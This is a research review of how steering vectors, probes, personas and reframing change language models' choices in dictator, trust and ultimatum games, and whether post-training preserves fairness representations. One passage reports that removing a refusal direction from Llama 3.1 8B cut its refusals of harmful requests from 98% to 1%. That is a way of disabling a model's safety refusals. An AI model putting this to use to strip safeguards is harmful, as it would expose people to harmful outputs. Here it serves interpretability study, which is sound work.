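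The dictator-game vector also changed the model's behavior in other games. In the trust game, the model as first player sent 16.4 percent of its money by default, 43.2 percent with positive steering and 2.8 percent with negative steering. The vector also shifted contributions in the public goods game and behavior in both roles of the ultimatum game. It hardly changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, so it does more than push the model toward larger or smaller numbers.

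The two games share a direction in the model's activations that can change its choices, but its default choices carried over much less well from one game to the other. The model gave away almost half its money when it could get nothing back, but sent only about a sixth when the money would grow and some of it might return. A generally generous player should send at least as much in the second case, so the model doesn't follow the same norm in both games.

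### Two opposite meanings of altruism

When Zhang and colleagues steered the responder in the ultimatum game toward generosity, its minimum acceptable offer rose. A pure altruist would accept less, because refusing also costs the proposer money. The steering vector seems to reflect a preference for equal splits more than concern for the other player.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used the opposite definition in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, which compares prompting and steering on Llama 3.3 70B. They counted accepting an offer as altruistic and rejecting it as not altruistic. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell the two apart, then steered the model along the direction the probe had learned. Steering toward "altruism" would therefore make a model less demanding in this study but more demanding in the other.

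The probe may have learned to detect large offers rather than altruism. The researchers produced the training examples by varying the size of the offer, and the model accepted the larger ones, so offer size alone could separate the two groups. Steering along the probe's direction might then make the model react as if the offer were larger.

In the ultimatum game, the model began to accept offers at about 30 tokens out of 100 by default, and at 10 when told to be altruistic. Six worked examples with written reasoning moved the threshold between about 10 and 40, depending on how many of the examples showed an offer being accepted. Probe steering moved it between about 30 and 60, so steering had no clear advantage over prompts in this game, although it gave much finer control than prompts in a gambling task. If a few examples in the prompt can move the threshold as far as a steering vector can,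 a successful vector is little evidence that the model has a norm that doesn't depend on the prompt.

Fan and colleagues also listed the features most active during ordinary play. The top ones concerned payoffs in social settings, game theory and the language of negotiation, and a lower-ranked one responded to descriptions of research experiments. The model evidently represented what kind of task it was in. The altruism feature was not on the list, and it became the most active feature only when the researchers later boosted it.

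### Estimated dislike of inequality

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, measured models' preferences from their choices, then tried several ways of changing those preferences. In its dictator game, the recipient can refuse the offer, but if they do, the dictator keeps everything. The table shows the approximate share that some of the ten models gave away, based on the study's regressions.

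| Model | Advising the dictator | Playing, first-person description | Playing, third-person description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The amount of money made almost no difference. Some of the stated reasons show confusion about the rules. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by saying that responders commonly accept such offers. It seems to have applied reasoning from the ultimatum game to a game in which a refusal would have cost it nothing.

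Cook and colleagues then fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the choices, adding a term for random variation. They estimated b, the dislike of being ahead, at between about 1.5 and 3.7 for every model except Maverick and Gemma. Maverick's estimate was 0.17, and Gemma's could not be calculated because it always chose zero. They cite human averages of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the formula's two parameters and conclude that most models dislike inequality more than people do.

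These estimates are less informative than they look. A player with b above 1 would destroy their own money to avoid being ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out and a dictator game can't test. The choices also can't determine a, b and the amount of noise separately. The predicted offers depend only on two quantities, how steeply utility rises toward an equal split and how steeply it falls beyond it, each relative to the noise:

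(2b − 1) / noise  and  (1 + 2a) / noise

Many combinations of b, a and noise give the same two values. The published estimates for Phi 4 are equivalent to b = 1.48, a = 1.82 and noise of 0.31, but b = 0.81, a = 0.24 and noise of 0.10 predict practically the same offers. The choices show that b is above 0.5 in most of the models, and therefore above both human averages, but they don't show by how much.

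### Reframing, personas and steering

Reframing the game changed the models' choices much more than personas did. Cook and colleagues rewrote the dictator game as a currency trade, in which a trader can offer a buyer a discount but gets the full market price if the buyer refuses. The payoff structure stayed the same, but offers moved toward zero, reaching it in both Llama 4 models. Personas describing 60 fictional Americans explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma's offers but at most 6 percent in the six other models tested.

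The researchers found from the models' reasoning that the trading version worked partly by steering the models away from the academic literature on these games. But it also changes what a fair person would do, because the trader already owns the position and the buyer has no claim to a discount, whereas the dictator receives a sum to divide. People who split a windfall equally don't usually give half their savings to a bank. A model that shares in the first case but not the second may have a fairness norm with sensible conditions.

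Cook and colleagues also built a steering vector from the trading version by contrasting a "fair and equitable agent" with a "rationally optimizing agent". Applying it to the ordinary dictator game shifted offers considerably, toward zero in one direction and toward half in the other. At extreme strengths, it pushed even Gemma toward an equal split.

### Representing a norm and acting on it

A steering vector that makes a model share doesn't show that the model has a norm of sharing, or is inclined to share without steering. Gemma is the clearest example. It gave nothing whenever it played without a persona or steering, yet steering it along a direction in its activations could make it share. This shows only that Gemma represents a concept related to sharing and that the concept can affect its output. Similarly, one could probably find a direction for writing in Italian in a model that always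 answers in English.

A better test of inclination is to remove the direction under a neutral prompt and see whether the behavior disappears. Du, Li and colleagues did this for refusals of harmful requests in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). They also tried directions taken from earlier versions of the same model, to test whether the model uses something that was there before post-training. The table shows how often the finished Llama 3.1 8B refused.

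| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The finished model | 1% | 100% |
| An instruction-tuned version | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The tuned model's refusals depend on its own refusal direction, and the base model's direction is a poor substitute. For truthfulness, however, a probe trained on the base model's activations classified statements as true or false in the tuned model about as accurately as the tuned model's own probe, and steering with the base model's direction worked equally well. Post-training evidently preserves some representations and changes others, so its effect on fairness representations has to be tested separately.

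Even a failed transfer can mislead, because the base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests and its refusal direction may have been hard to find. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a direction the standard method fails to extract from one model can sometimes be recovered from a related fine-tuned version. Steering is also unpredictable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which it was unreliable or had the opposite of the intended effect.

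*The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports the view that assistants inherit their character from pretraining. The study took a direction associated with the default assistant from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to their base models, which then began to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. It concludes that the assistant mainly builds on human characters already in the base model, and that later training adds associations such as being an AI. However, this result concerns helpfulness rather than fairness, and steering a base model toward a character doesn't show that the model would adopt it without steering.

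No published study appears to have fully compared how the base, instruction-tuned and finished versions of one model represent generosity when dividing money. To do so, researchers would extract a generous–selfish direction from each version and test each direction in all three. They would also record what each version offers by default and how the offer changes when they remove the direction. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts should be stories that stop just before a character names a sum.

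The norm would very likely have survived if the base model's direction worked in the finished model, both models offered half, and removing the direction lowered both offers. If the direction worked equally well but only the finished model offered half, the model would have learned the concept in pretraining and the inclination to use it in post-training. If the direction worked equally well but only the base model offered half, the norm would persist in the finished model's activations without showing in its offers.

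Researchers would also need to extract each direction several times from fresh prompts. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this for cooperation, their three new vectors were nearly identical to each other but almost unrelated to the original. Setting the activations' component along the original vector at a single layer could raise the probability of cooperating to 92.5 percent, while doing the same with the new direction never raised it much above 50 percent.
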